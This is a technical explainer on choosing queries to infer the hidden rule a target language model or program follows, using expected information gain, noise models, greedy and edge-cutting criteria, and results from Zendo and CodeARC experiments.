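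They tested the method on a version of Zendo, a game in which players discover a hidden rule about scenes of coloured blocks, such as "nothing is upright" or "a red is bigger than all non reds". The player sees one scene that follows the rule, then builds seven more and learns whether each follows it. The player then judges eight test scenes, four of which follow the rule. The human scores come from an earlier study in which 30 people each played ten games. Each score in the table is the total probability given to the correct judgments on the eight test scenes, so guessing would earn 4.

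| Method | Score out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Language model playing directly | 4.60 |
| People | 5.26 |
| Pool revised after each experiment, fuzzy rules | 5.35 |
| Batch of rules written from all the results, exact rules | 6.01 |
| The same, with the best rule then refined | 6.18 |
| Pool revised after each experiment, exact rules | 6.55 |

The lead over batch refinement is a modest 0.37, and each score has a standard error of about 0.13. The lead also depends on how many rules the proposal model writes. With one call per round (15 rules) instead of five, all three exact methods scored about 6.15. The lead was larger in a second task, where the player had to work out which objects set off a machine. The revised pool got every test case right in 7 of 20 games, while batch refinement did so in 3.

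Exact rules suit Zendo because the feedback is never wrong, but the table makes fuzzy rules look worse than they are. At the average noise rates, even a player who was certain of the right rule would give only 0.7 to each correct yes and 0.9 to each correct no, for a total of 6.4. An examiner who expects slips to be rare would assume much less noise and lose less.

The exact version was better at finding the hidden rule but much worse at predicting what people would say about it. It explained 10% of the variation in human accuracy across the ten rules and the two kinds of test scene, while the fuzzy version explained 57%. An examiner wants to predict what a target model will say, including its mistakes, which is a reason to allow for some noise even when the answers look clean.

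When the pool of candidate rules is small, the order of the answers can affect the weights. Under Bayes' rule it shouldn't, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to the examples 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39. People who see 31 early tend to settle on the rule "numbers around 30", while those who see it near the end tend to ignore it and settle on "multiples of three". A pool of 70 rules reproduced this effect, and a pool of 20 reproduced the stronger effect found in distracted people.

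The researchers counted this as a success because they were modelling human learning, but for an examiner it is an error. It helps to keep every rule that has ever been in the pool, reweight them all against the full set of answers at the end, and repeat the search with the answers shuffled.

Pools can also lose variety because the weights quickly become lopsided. At 10% noise, a rule that correctly predicts five more answers than its rival has 9^5, or 59,049, times the likelihood. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) flattens the weights at the start of a search and sharpens them as it goes on. For example, dividing the logarithm of that ratio by 10 reduces the ratio to 3. Flattening keeps rival rules in the pool during the search, but flattened weights aren't posterior probabilities, so the examiner should compute the final weights from the unflattened likelihoods.

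### When the same question gets different answers

A language model normally picks each word at random from the probable ones. At a sampling temperature of 0, it always takes the most probable word, so repeated runs mostly agree. This consistency doesn't make the answers more representative of what the model does at its usual setting. In the extended version of *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5.4 mini failed 4 of 15 household tasks at temperature 0 in a text simulation called ALFWorld. At temperature 1, it completed two of those four in at least 10 of 15 runs. The examiner should query the target model at the temperature people will use.

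The wording of the question can also matter, as it did when Padmanabhan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the number game. If "Is 12 in the set?" and "Does 12 belong?" get different replies, a rule based only on the number cannot explain both, so it is safest to treat a reworded question as a new input and record the wording with the answer.

Repeating a prompt shows how the model answers that prompt, but the repeats are not independent evidence about a rule. The model might get 12 wrong every time for a reason specific to that input. Suppose that it reliably departs from its rule on 5% of inputs, and also slips at random on 5% of runs. A single no at 12 then favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by a factor of 9.5. A second no at 12 raises the factor to 18, and after ten it is still only 19, because the answers could all come from one reliable departure. One no at 12 and one at 20 give a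 factor of 91. Treating the ten answers at 12 as independent tests would give a factor of about 6 billion.

Two or three runs are therefore usually enough for one input, because they will expose most slips. After that, it is better to try another input on which the same candidates disagree. Inputs on which all four rules agree, such as 32, can't help to choose among them, but a few of these inputs give an estimate of the noise rate, provided that the true rule is on the list.

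An average noise rate can hide a pattern across inputs. Kher and colleagues had another model compare the replies of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to 80 prompts from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. GPT-4o mini won about half the time overall, but it won more than 75% of the time on 23 of the prompts, and GPT-4.1 nano did so on about 20 others. Similarly, if a rule mispredicts 10% of answers, the model may depart from the rule 10% of the time on every input, or it may always depart from the rule on a tenth of inputs. In the second case, the rule is probably missing an exception.

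Kher and colleagues also worked out how to divide runs among a fixed set of prompts. A prompt's *pass rate* is the probability that a run shows the behaviour of interest, and the goal is to count the prompts whose pass rate exceeds some threshold. With a uniform prior, a prompt that has shown the behaviour in r of n runs has an estimated pass rate of (r + 1)/(n + 2). A prompt with probability γ of falling short of the threshold adds γ(1 − γ) to the variance of the count. The next run goes to the prompt where it is expected to reduce that variance most.

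With a threshold of one half, for example, running an untried prompt once lowers the variance by 0.063. Another run of a prompt that has passed 5 of 10 runs lowers it by only 0.013, and a prompt that has passed 10 of 10 has almost no variance left to remove.

Compared with cycling through the prompts in order, this greedy method needed 43–44% fewer runs on average to estimate the count to the same accuracy on the two agentic benchmarks, ALFWorld and a set of web-search questions called GAIA, and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench. It brought little gain on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, where a pass meant a refusal and the threshold was 0.95. GPT-4o mini refused nearly all of them, and it takes many runs to establish that a pass rate is above 0.95, so both methods used their runs on much the same prompts. With the threshold at 0.8 or below, the greedy method needed 54–84% fewer runs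 on JailbreakBench. The agentic tests were small, with 15 tasks and 27 questions, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other sets.

An examiner would naturally set the threshold at one half, since that decides whether to record the model's usual answer as yes or no. The method treats the prompts as independent, so an answer at 12 doesn't change the estimate at 20. It can show which recorded answers are still uncertain, but it may use runs on an input where the candidate rules all agree.

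## Choosing the next input

Before making a query, the examiner can calculate how each possible answer would change the weights on the candidate rules. Some inputs are useless whatever the target model answers, while others would remove most of the uncertainty about the rules in a single query. The calculation uses only the candidate rules, so it requires no queries.

### Expected information gain

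The *expected information gain* (EIG) of an input x is the entropy of the candidates now, minus the average entropy after the answer:

EIG(x) = H(h) − Σ_y P(y | x) · H(h | x, y).

Here h is the unknown rule and P(y | x) is the probability of answer y, the same total that Bayes' rule divides by.

In the running example, the entropy before testing 12 is 1.846 bits. A yes has probability 0.5 and would leave "even numbers" with probability 0.6 and "multiples of 4" with 0.4, for an entropy of 0.971 bits. A no would leave "powers of two" with probability 0.8 and "multiples of 8" with 0.2, for an entropy of 0.722 bits. The average entropy after the test is 0.846 bits, so the expected gain is 1 bit.

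There is a shorter way to get the same number. The entropy of the rule and the answer taken together is the same whichever of the two comes first in the sum:

H(h) + Σ_h P(h) · H(y | x, h) = H(y | x) + Σ_y P(y | x) · H(h | x, y).

Rearranging gives

EIG(x) = H(y | x) − Σ_h P(h) · H(y | x, h).

The first term is the examiner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the examiner knew the rule. With exact rules, the second term is zero, so the gain equals the entropy of the predicted answer. Chan and Cotterell prove this for equivalence classes of programs. To compute the gain, the examiner then only has to add up the weights of the rules that predict a yes. For the input 12, these weights sum to 0.5, so the gain is 1 bit.

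With noise, the second term is the entropy of the noise. At a noise rate of 10%, that is 0.469 bits on every input, so the gain at 12 falls to 0.531 bits. At 24, the probability of a yes is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The entropy of the answer is then 0.981 bits, so the gain is 0.512 bits.

| Query | Probability of yes (exact rules) | A yes rules out | A no rules out | Gain in bits, exact rules | Gain in bits, 10% noise |
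|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.0 | none | A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | D | A, B, C | 0.469 | 0.211 |
| 2 | 0.7 | C, D | A, B | 0.881 | 0.456 |
| 10 | 0.3 | A, C, D | B | 0.881 | 0.456 |
| 24 | 0.6 | A | B, C, D | 0.971 | 0.512 |
| 12 | 0.5 | A, D | B, C | 1 | 0.531 |

(A is "powers of two", B "even numbers", C "multiples of 4" and D "multiples of 8". With noise, an answer lowers the weight of the rules it contradicts but doesn't rule them out.)

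The best query splits the weight most evenly between rules that predict yes and rules that predict no. Twelve of the hundred numbers, including 20 and 28, split it the same way 12 does. A yes to 10 would identify the rule in one step, but the answer would be no seven times out of ten, and a no would eliminate only "even numbers".

These scores depend on the weights given to the rules. If all four rules had equal weight, inputs 2 and 12 would tie at 1 bit, and inputs 4, 10 and 24 would each score 0.811 bits. Since 12 is best or tied for best under both weightings, an examiner who distrusts the prior can still choose it with some confidence.

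Subtracting the noise matters most when some inputs are noisier than others. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 20 Questions, in which a language model tries to guess a famous person. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the person were known, so the question is expected to provide 0.80 bits of information about who the person is. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain, because hardly anyone knows the answer even for a named person. The target model may likewise answer some inputs differently from run to run. An examiner who looked only for unpredictable answers would keep choosing those inputs and learn almost nothing.

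Noise can also depend on the predicted answer. Piriyakulkij and colleagues' fuzzy rules assume average rates of 70% yes when a case satisfies the rule and 90% no when it doesn't. At these rates, testing 10 gains 0.263 bits and testing 2 gains 0.241, although the two tie in the table. Testing 2 gains less because the rules that predict a yes have more total weight at 2 than at 10, and a predicted yes is less reliable than a predicted no.

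### How many queries it takes

Choudhury and colleagues trace this measure to the statistician Dennis Lindley, whose 1956 paper was about the information an experiment provides. Chan and Cotterell also credit David MacKay, who wrote in 1992 about using information to choose data. Both treat information as the aim. A different criterion, the *value of information*, measures how much an answer would improve a decision. Suppose the examiner had to name one rule immediately after the next answer. Naming "powers of two" now would be right 40% of the time. After querying any one of 10, 12 or 24, naming the most probable rule would be right 70% of the time. The three queries tie by this measure, though they leave different amounts of uncertainty for later queries to remove.

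A yes/no answer gives at most 1 bit of information, so no plan of yes/no queries can identify the exact rule in fewer queries, on average, than the entropy of the list in bits. In the running example, the entropy is 1.85 bits. If every query halves the candidates, 1,024 equally probable rules take 10 queries and about a million take 20, so doubling the list adds only one query.

Most queries don't split the weight exactly in half. Chan and Cotterell allow for this by counting the information that a query is guaranteed to bring, which is −log₂ of the probability of its likeliest answer. For exact rules, this is 1 bit at 12, 0.74 at 24, 0.51 at 2 and 10, and 0.15 at 4. If every query brings at least γ bits, and the true rule's class starts with a weight p of at most one half, the number of queries before some class holds more than half of the weight is at most

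⌊(1/γ) · log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. A rule that starts at 0.001 needs at most 9 queries if each brings 1 bit, and at most 13 if each brings 0.7. The bound holds however the examiner picks the queries. Picking them by expected gain helps by keeping γ high.

Choosing the input with the highest gain at each step is a *greedy* method, because it doesn't take later queries into account. In the running example, the greedy examiner starts with 12, then tries 10 after a yes or 24 after a no, and so always needs two queries. A better plan starts with 24. A no leaves only "powers of two", so 40% of the time the examiner is finished after one query. After a yes, 10 separates "even numbers" from the other two rules, and if the answer to 10 is no, 12 separates those two. The average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 queries, slightly fewer than the greedy method's two.

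As Chan and Cotterell report, Sanjoy Dasgupta proved in 2004 that greedy uses, on average, at most 4 ln(1/p_min) times as many queries as the best plan, where p_min is the smallest weight on the list. For the running example, this limit is 9.2, but the actual factor is 1.05. The limit is weak when some candidates have tiny weights, as they often do under a language-model prior. To fix this, the examiner can raise the smallest weights to about 1/K², where K is the number of rules, and use the adjusted weights only for choosing queries. The limit then grows with the logarithm of K. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, credit this remedy to Kosaraju and colleagues.

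No known fast method is guaranteed to do much better than the greedy method. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) cites a proof that finding a plan within a given factor of the best one is NP-hard if that factor grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of candidates. This means no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

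Golovin and Krause explain why the greedy method works well. They define *adaptive submodularity*, a form of diminishing returns in which the expected benefit of a query never rises as more answers come in. A query that would help little now won't help much later, so the greedy method loses little by skipping it.

The property holds for the weight that a query is expected to eliminate, measured in the original weights. At the start, querying 10 has a 30% chance of eliminating 0.7 and a 70% chance of eliminating 0.3, an average of 0.42. After a yes to 12, only "even numbers" (0.3) and "multiples of 4" (0.2) remain, and the average falls to 0.24, but the gain in bits rises from 0.881 to 0.971. The proof therefore uses eliminated weight instead of bits. For yes/no answers from exact rules, both measures favour the most even split, so the choice of query is the same.

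The same property saves computation when there are many inputs to score. An input's new score can't be higher than its old one, so the examiner can rescore the inputs from highest old score to lowest, and stop once one of the new scores is at least as high as the old scores of all the remaining inputs.

Golovin and Krause first claimed that, for all problems with this property, greedy does at most a logarithmic factor worse than the best plan, but the revised text of their paper gives the square of that factor. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) then showed that the logarithmic factor holds, up to a constant. Dasgupta's proof of the limit for exact rules doesn't depend on this guarantee.

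### When halving is impossible or beside the point

Suppose a target model approves every loan applicant except those from one town, and the examiner has eight equally weighted candidate rules, each naming a different town. An ordinary application mentions one town, so each query can test only one rule. The first query yields 0.544 bits of information. The examiner needs 4.4 queries on average and seven in the worst case, whereas halving the candidates each time would take three. With a hundred towns, the average is about 50. A cleverer plan wouldn't help, because the available inputs limit the examiner. But if the model reacts to any mention of the town, an application listing past addresses in four of the eight towns would halve the candidates.

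Golovin and colleagues use a case like this to show that scoring queries by how much they shrink the list can waste queries when the examiner wants to know only one thing. Suppose the examiner only wants to know whether the excluded town is the eighth one. One query about that town gives the answer, but all eight towns score the same, so the examiner may go through half the list before reaching it. The examiner can avoid this by grouping the candidates by what they want to know and computing the gain over the groups. For the same reason, an examiner who wanted only to test the stated rule in the running example would choose 24 over 12.

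Computing the gain over groups can also fail when two queries are useful only in combination. Suppose the target model marks essays 1 or 2, and the examiner doesn't know which mark is better. One candidate rule favours long essays and the other favours formal ones, and all four combinations of rule and better mark are equally probable. If a long, informal essay gets a 1, the model could be using the length rule with 1 as the better mark, or the formality rule with 2 as the better mark. A long, formal essay gets the better mark under both rules, so it shows which mark is better but not which rule the model uses. The two queries together give 1 bit of information about the rule, although either one alone gives 0 bits.

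Greedy selection gives no reason to choose either essay. Golovin and colleagues build large cases on this principle. In one with 1,024 groups, 11 queries in the right order are enough, but a greedy examiner who scores queries only by the weights of the groups needs about 512 on average, or never finishes. Choosing queries by their value of information fails in the same way.

Their solution is a criterion called *equivalence class edge cutting*. The examiner draws a line between each pair of hypotheses they want to tell apart and gives it a weight equal to the product of the two probabilities. An answer cuts a line if it rules out the hypothesis at either end, and the examiner picks the query expected to cut the most weight. In the essay example there are four hypotheses, since each of the two rules can go with either meaning of the marks. Four lines connect hypotheses with different rules,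 and either essay cuts three of them whatever the mark. Edge cutting therefore gives both essays a high score, while information gain gives them zero. In the running example, both criteria choose 12 as the best query. The lines have a total weight of 0.35, and querying 12 is expected to cut 0.300 of it, compared with 0.284 for querying 24.

The groups were a way to handle noise. Suppose that exactly one of the target model's answers to the numbers from 1 to 100 is a slip, but the examiner doesn't know which. The examiner can replace each rule with 100 copies, each with a different answer flipped, so the four rules become 400 exact hypotheses in four groups. Any two of the four rules differ on at least three numbers, so the answers to all 100 numbers would still identify the right group. The examiner doesn't need to know which copy is right, so edge cutting draws no lines between copies of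 the same rule.

Golovin and colleagues prove that edge cutting uses at most (2 ln(1/p_min) + 1) times as many queries as the best plan, where p_min is now the smallest weight of any copy. The constants are uncertain because the proof uses the bound that Golovin and Krause later revised, but the 2022 result supports the logarithmic factor.

Real errors are less regular than one flipped answer in a hundred. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that if any answer may be wrong, some chance of error remains even after every available test. Noise can also make a bad criterion for choosing inputs worse than random choice, as happened with three common criteria, including the value of information, in simulations by Golovin and colleagues.

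### Other ways to choose

An examiner can choose the input on which the candidates disagree most. One measure of disagreement is the probability that two rules, drawn at random by weight, predict different answers. For the running example, it is 0.5 at 12, 0.48 at 24, 0.42 at 2 and 10, and 0.18 at 4, which is the same order as expected gain. (It is also the weight that the query is expected to eliminate, which is why 10 has 0.42 again.)

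Disagreement is most useful when the answers are free text. Two rules for summarising an article will hardly ever predict identical wording, so information gain computed from exact matches would hardly differ between inputs. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) uses a graded measure of disagreement to find the best of several language models for a task with as few reference answers as possible. Its method picks the prompt on which the models most likely to be best give the least similar responses, according to a standard text-similarity score. The paper derives this method from information gain through a series of approximations. An examiner could apply it to candidate rules by comparing the texts that the rules predict.

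When there are more than two possible answers, the criteria can favour different inputs. Suppose there are ten equally probable rules. On one input, five rules predict one answer and five predict another. On a second input, seven rules predict the same answer, and each of the other three predicts an answer that no other rule does. Information gain favours the second input, with an expected gain of 1.36 bits compared with 1 bit for the first. Disagreement slightly favours the first, by 0.50 to 0.48.

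A cautious examiner would also choose the first input, because it is certain to eliminate five rules, while the second may eliminate only three. This is the *worst-case* (or minimax) criterion, which picks the input whose least helpful answer eliminates the most rules. It can work by counting rules and ignoring their weights, so a bad prior can't distort the choice. In the running example, the input 2 is then as good as 12, since either leaves two rules. The drawback of counting is that a silly rule matters as much as a sensible one.

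Another approach is to choose inputs unlike those already tried. Chan and Cotterell test a version that compares inputs by their three-character sequences and picks the one least similar to its closest match among earlier inputs. This approach ignores the candidate rules, so it makes many queries on which they all agree. For the same reason, it can reveal behaviour that none of them predicts. After 8, 16 and 64, it might well try 9 or 3, and a yes there would show that the list of candidates is missing a rule.

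Random inputs also have that advantage, but they are inefficient. In the running example, a random number from 1 to 100 gives 0.43 bits of information on average, and more than half of the numbers give none. Rules that rarely differ take more random queries to tell apart. If a candidate is wrong on 1% of inputs, it takes 299 random queries to have a 95% chance of finding an error. Chan and Cotterell avoid most of these queries by querying the target only on the inputs in their random comparison set that best separate the candidates.

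A separate random sample of queries is still worth keeping, because the error rate on it estimates the error rate in ordinary use, even if the true rule was never on the list. The examiner chose the other inputs for their difficulty, so the error rate on those would be a biased estimate.

#### Several queries at once

Sending several queries together is sometimes faster than waiting for each answer, but the inputs with the highest individual scores can make a poor batch. Inputs 12 and 20 each give 1 bit, but with exact rules the second adds nothing to the first because it makes the same split. It is better to pick 12 and then the input that adds the most to it, which is 2, even though 24 scores higher on its own. The four rules predict four different pairs of answers to 12 and 2, so this batch identifies the rule in one round.

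A fixed batch of queries doesn't always work as well as choosing them one at a time. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* describes work on a compromise, in which the examiner sends queries in a few rounds. Adding rounds brings the resources used closer to what the best plan would use. When the target is noisy, it makes more sense to send 12 and 20 together, because the answer to 20 helps expose an error in the answer to 12.

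#### Looking further ahead

The examiner could instead plan several queries ahead. In the running example, this saves a tenth of a query on average. With four rules, it is easy to check every plan by hand, but the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of rules and inputs. Planning two steps ahead is worthwhile when every query on its own scores near zero, as with the essays. It would then also be worth checking whether the list includes an unknown that a preliminary query could settle, such as which mark is better.

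Queries may also take different amounts of time. A yes/no question takes a second, but a task in which the model has to browse the web may take an hour. The usual adjustment is to divide each query's score by the time it takes and choose the query with the highest ratio.

### Where the inputs come from

The examiner can score every input when the inputs are whole numbers up to 100. There are too many possible texts to score them all, so the examiner first has to find or write a manageable set.

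The simplest source of inputs is a fixed pool of real ones, such as last year's loan applications. Durmazkeser and colleagues use pools of 200 to 1,000 questions from existing benchmarks. If real inputs are scarce, a language model can write more. For each of their programming problems, Chan and Cotterell had Llama 3.1-8B write 64 inputs after seeing ten examples, at a high sampling temperature. When Llama saw only one example, the accuracy of the whole procedure changed by at most two percentage points for five of the six models that proposed programs. For the sixth, Qwen2.5-32B, it fell from 34% to 28%.

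A pool of inputs can separate two rules only if they give different answers on at least one input in it. Two rules for loan applications may give the same answers on all 500 past cases and still differ on an applicant with two mortgages. The examiner can then ask a language model for an input on which the two rules should give different answers. Running both rules on the suggested input shows whether the answers differ, so a poor suggestion wastes only the time taken to generate it. If the rules are code, a program can also alter real inputs at random until the two rules' outputs differ.

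Choudhury and colleagues compare two ways for a language model to propose questions. In the first, the model sees only the answers so far. In the second, it also sees the current candidates and tries to divide them into roughly equal groups. In both cases, the method scores the proposed questions by expected gain and keeps the best. Showing the candidates tends to produce more informative questions, but those questions may suit only the candidates shown. This is a risk if the list is incomplete, so it is safer to mix both kinds of question.

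Inputs that separate two rules are often odd, because the rules agree on most ordinary cases. To separate "reject applicants with high debts" from "reject applicants with low incomes", the examiner might invent someone who earns two million a year and owes three million. The target model might treat this as a typing error or a trick, or respond to factors that never arise with ordinary applicants. Its answer would then be evidence of how it handles strange applications, but perhaps not of the rule it normally follows.

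Padmanabhan and colleagues found that a change in presentation alone can alter GPT-4o's pattern of answers in the number game. An input that draws attention to one feature, as a contrived example often does, might have a similar effect.

The running example has a small case of this too. The numbers 1 and 24 both separate "powers of two" from the other rules, each with a gain of 0.971 bits, but 1 is more likely to mislead the examiner. People easily forget that 1 is a power of two (2⁰ = 1). A model that follows "powers of two" might overlook this and answer no to 1, and the examiner would wrongly count the answer against the rule.

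When two inputs have nearly the same score, the examiner should choose the more ordinary one. If no existing input will do, the examiner can make the smallest possible change to a real one, as Mayne and colleagues did when they swapped only the genders in the traffic dilemma. It also helps to test the same split with several inputs that look different. If the only input that contradicts a rule is contrived, the rule may still describe the ordinary cases, so the examiner should look for a more natural input with the same split before discarding the rule.

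## A complete run, from first candidates to stopping

Chan and Cotterell's algorithm lists, weighs and queries candidates in one loop. Its targets are hidden Python functions, which always give the same output for the same input, so the algorithm treats every answer as final. A run with the settings from their main experiments goes as follows.

1. A language model writes 64 inputs of the kind that matter to the examiner. These form the comparison set, and every query comes from it.
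2. The proposal model sees the input-output examples available at the start (the *seed examples*) and writes 64 programs. Any program that fails to reproduce the seed examples gets a weight of zero.
3. The algorithm runs the programs on the whole comparison set and puts those with identical outputs into one equivalence class.
4. If one class holds more than half of the weight, the algorithm stops and returns a program from that class.
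5. Otherwise, it queries the target on the input with the highest expected information gain, sets the weight of every contradicted program to zero, and rescales the rest.
6. If only a few programs still carry weight, it shows the proposal model all the answers so far and draws 64 new programs. It then goes back to the check for a majority.

"A few" means an *effective sample size* below 4. The effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², where w runs over the programs' weights. It is 64 for 64 equal weights and 3 for three equal weights, but only 1.2 if one program has a weight of 0.9 and another has 0.1. When it falls below 4, the algorithm draws new programs before it next checks for a majority. If only two or three programs happen to remain after a query, none of them can pass that check without being compared with new ones.

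In the running example, no rule starts with more than half of the weight, so the algorithm queries 12. The answer is no, which raises the weight of "powers of two" to 0.8, and the algorithm stops. "Multiples of 8" still fits every answer, and querying 24 would have distinguished the two rules. A yes to 12 would also have ended the run, with "even numbers" at 0.6.

### What the importance weights correct

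The first 64 programs are random draws from the prior, so about 16 of them come from a class with a prior of 0.25. The algorithm can weight all the programs that fit the seed examples equally, because the number drawn from each class already reflects its prior.

Programs drawn later come from a different prompt, which includes the new answers. Suppose two programs fit every answer and have priors of 0.02 and 0.01. With the longer prompt, the proposal model writes the first with probability 0.08 and the second with probability 0.01. The first then turns up eight times as often, although the prior favours it only two to one. To correct for this, the algorithm gives each program that fits the weight

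w = p⁰(f) / q(f),

where p⁰(f) is its probability under the original prompt and q(f) its probability under the current one. The first program gets 0.02/0.08 = 0.25 and the second gets 0.01/0.01 = 1. Eight draws at 0.25 and one draw at 1 restore the ratio of two to one. Companies that sell access to their models may hide these probabilities, as Ellis found with GPT-4, so the proposal model may have to be an open one.

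The weights in the experiments are approximate. The models reason before writing a program and sample at different temperatures, but the algorithm uses only the probability of the finished code and ignores the temperature. On 100 problems, the approximate weights did about as well as exact ones. For all six models tested, both needed fewer examples than equal weights, though accuracy did not differ significantly.

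### The two guarantees

The bound given earlier for merged rules, [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] / N, also limits the error of the returned program. With a prior of p = 1/1000, N = 256 inputs and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the program is wrong on at most (6.91 + 3.00) / 256 = 3.9% of new inputs. With the 64 inputs used in the main experiments, the limit is 15.5%.

This holds if the comparison set is a random sample of the same population as the new inputs, and if the prior was fixed before the sample was drawn. The returned program must also agree with the target on all 256 inputs, which the algorithm can't confirm because it queries only a few of them. The examiner therefore can't use 95% as their confidence in the result. If the winning class has a 60% probability of being the right one, the chance that the error exceeds 3.9% could be as high as 40% + 5% = 45%.

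The other guarantee limits the number of queries. Suppose the target's class starts with a weight of 1/1000 and each answer provides at least 0.7 bits. The earlier formula rounds log₂(500) / 0.7 = 12.8 down to 12 and adds one, so the run ends within 13 queries. The guarantee also requires that every query come from the comparison set, that the answers contain no errors, and that the target's class start with a weight above zero and no more than half.

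A run that ends within 13 queries can still return the wrong class, because a wrong class with a larger prior than the right one may also fit all the answers. If targets occurred as often as the prior implies, the winning class's final weight would equal its probability of being right, no matter how early the run stopped.

A larger comparison set tightens the limit on error but raises the limit on queries, because it splits the classes more finely and the target's class starts with less weight. Both guarantees assume exact weights, which 64 sampled programs only approximate.

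### Results on CodeARC

*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models can work out a hidden Python function. Its 1,114 functions come from three collections of programming problems, ranging from beginners' exercises to competition tasks. A model starts with a few examples and can query the function on inputs of its choice, up to 30 examples in all. It can also make up to two submissions to a testing tool, which searches for an input on which the submitted program and the hidden function disagree.

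Wei and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best, OpenAI's o3-mini, solved 52.7% of the problems. When the models could also see each function's name, such as "is_palindrome", o3-mini's score rose to 59.5%, and all the others improved too. A verbal hint evidently helps a model find the rule, which is another reason to include the target's stated rule in some of the proposal model's prompts.

Chan and Cotterell used the version without names and six smaller models. They compared their algorithm with the CodeARC agent, in which the same language model chooses the queries and decides when to stop. The table gives the share of problems solved.

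| Model | Agent, 1 seed example | Algorithm, 1 seed example | Agent, 10 seed examples | Algorithm, 10 seed examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 13.4% | 16.6% | 12.5% | 17.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 12.9% | 21.2% | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8% | 22.9% | 15.6% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.0% | 33.4% | 29.9% | 41.5% |
| Olmo3-7B | 6.4% | 24.0% | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 23.9% | 17.0% | 26.4% | 22.6% |

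The algorithm did better than the agent with five models and worse with Ministral-8B. The agent had the advantage of the testing tool, which the algorithm never used, but the algorithm wrote about 110 programs per problem, while the agent submitted at most three. To see whether the extra programs explained the gain, Chan and Cotterell drew 112 programs, made no queries, and returned one from the largest class that fitted the single seed example. With Qwen2.5-32B, this solved 22.4% of the problems, compared with 34.2% for the full algorithm in the same trial, so the queries helped.

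With one seed example, runs that returned a program had seen 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average. The averages over all runs are much higher (10.8 for Qwen2.5-32B, for example), which is about what you would get if you counted every run that found no suitable program as having used all 30 examples.

The choice of query made surprisingly little difference to accuracy. Inputs chosen by expected information gain guaranteed an average of 0.70 to 0.99 bits per query, depending on the model, compared with 0.31 to 0.52 for inputs chosen at random or to be unlike earlier ones. This saved about one example per run compared with random choice, but accuracy was within the noise of the best criterion for every model. Accuracy depended mostly on whether the 64 programs included a correct one. If they did, any of the criteria tended to find it within a few queries. Drawing more programs raised accuracy, which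 was still rising at 256 programs.

Other experiments suggest that the choice of query matters more when the right answer is sure to be among the candidates. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, built a program that tracks every possible solution to a puzzle and asks the most informative question. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate its play. Models trained on this program's games consistently beat those trained on games from a version that asked random questions. In these puzzles, unlike in CodeARC, the program's hypotheses always include the true solution, and the number of questions often limits success.

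An examiner who can run only a few queries should therefore choose them by information gain. If queries are easy to run, finding more candidate rules is probably a better use of effort.

### The overconfident prior

Most of the algorithm's failures on CodeARC happened well before it reached the limit of 30 examples. With one seed example, 13% to 49% of runs, depending on the model, ended because no sampled program fitted the answers. Another 34% to 63% ended with a wrong program.

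A run stops when one class has more than half of the weight. Between 52% and 72% of the runs that stopped this way were wrong, though fewer than half should have been if the weights were accurate. Part of the gap may come from the testing tool that judged the programs, because it searches for unusual inputs that the comparison set may not contain. But Chan and Cotterell also checked the weights from before any query against the truth, and for every model the leading class was right far less often than its weight implied.

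The prior is overconfident because it depends on how often a language model writes each program, and a model can write the same idea repeatedly without good evidence for it. Choudhury and colleagues also saw this repetition when they asked models to name possible answers in a guessing game. The models kept giving the same few answers, even with careful prompting and a high temperature.

An overconfident prior makes the algorithm stop too soon. In 1,878 of the 2,426 runs that Chan and Cotterell compared with their limit on queries, the algorithm stopped after a single query. A higher threshold would help, but only if the examiner then tests the leading rule against its rivals. Suppose a wrong class has a weight of 0.99, the right class has 0.01, and both fit every answer so far. A query that separates them has an expected gain of only 0.08 bits, so it looks hardly worth making, even though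 only such a query would expose the mistake.

Choudhury and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking for varied batches of candidates, removing duplicates, and giving the rest equal weight. This discards any real knowledge in the model's preferences. On CodeARC, equal weights required more queries without significantly improving accuracy. In that test, though, each sampled program had the same weight, so a class with many copies still got more total weight. It may be better to give each class equal weight and check whether the winner is the same under both priors.

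### When the target is a language model

A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so the weights have to allow for noise. The next table repeats the running example with 10% noise and a stopping threshold of 0.95. The second query is 24, which has the highest expected gain after the model answers no to 12.

| Candidate rule | Start | After a no at 12 | After a no at 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
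| A: powers of two | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.959 |
| B: even numbers | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.009 |
| C: multiples of 4 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.006 |
| D: multiples of 8 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.027 |

The original stopping rule, which requires a probability above one half, would have ended this run after the first query. But at that point there was a 32% chance that the model would answer yes to 24, which would have put "multiples of 8" at 0.50 and "powers of two" at 0.22. A candidate can easily lose its majority when answers are noisy, so the stopping rule needs a higher threshold.

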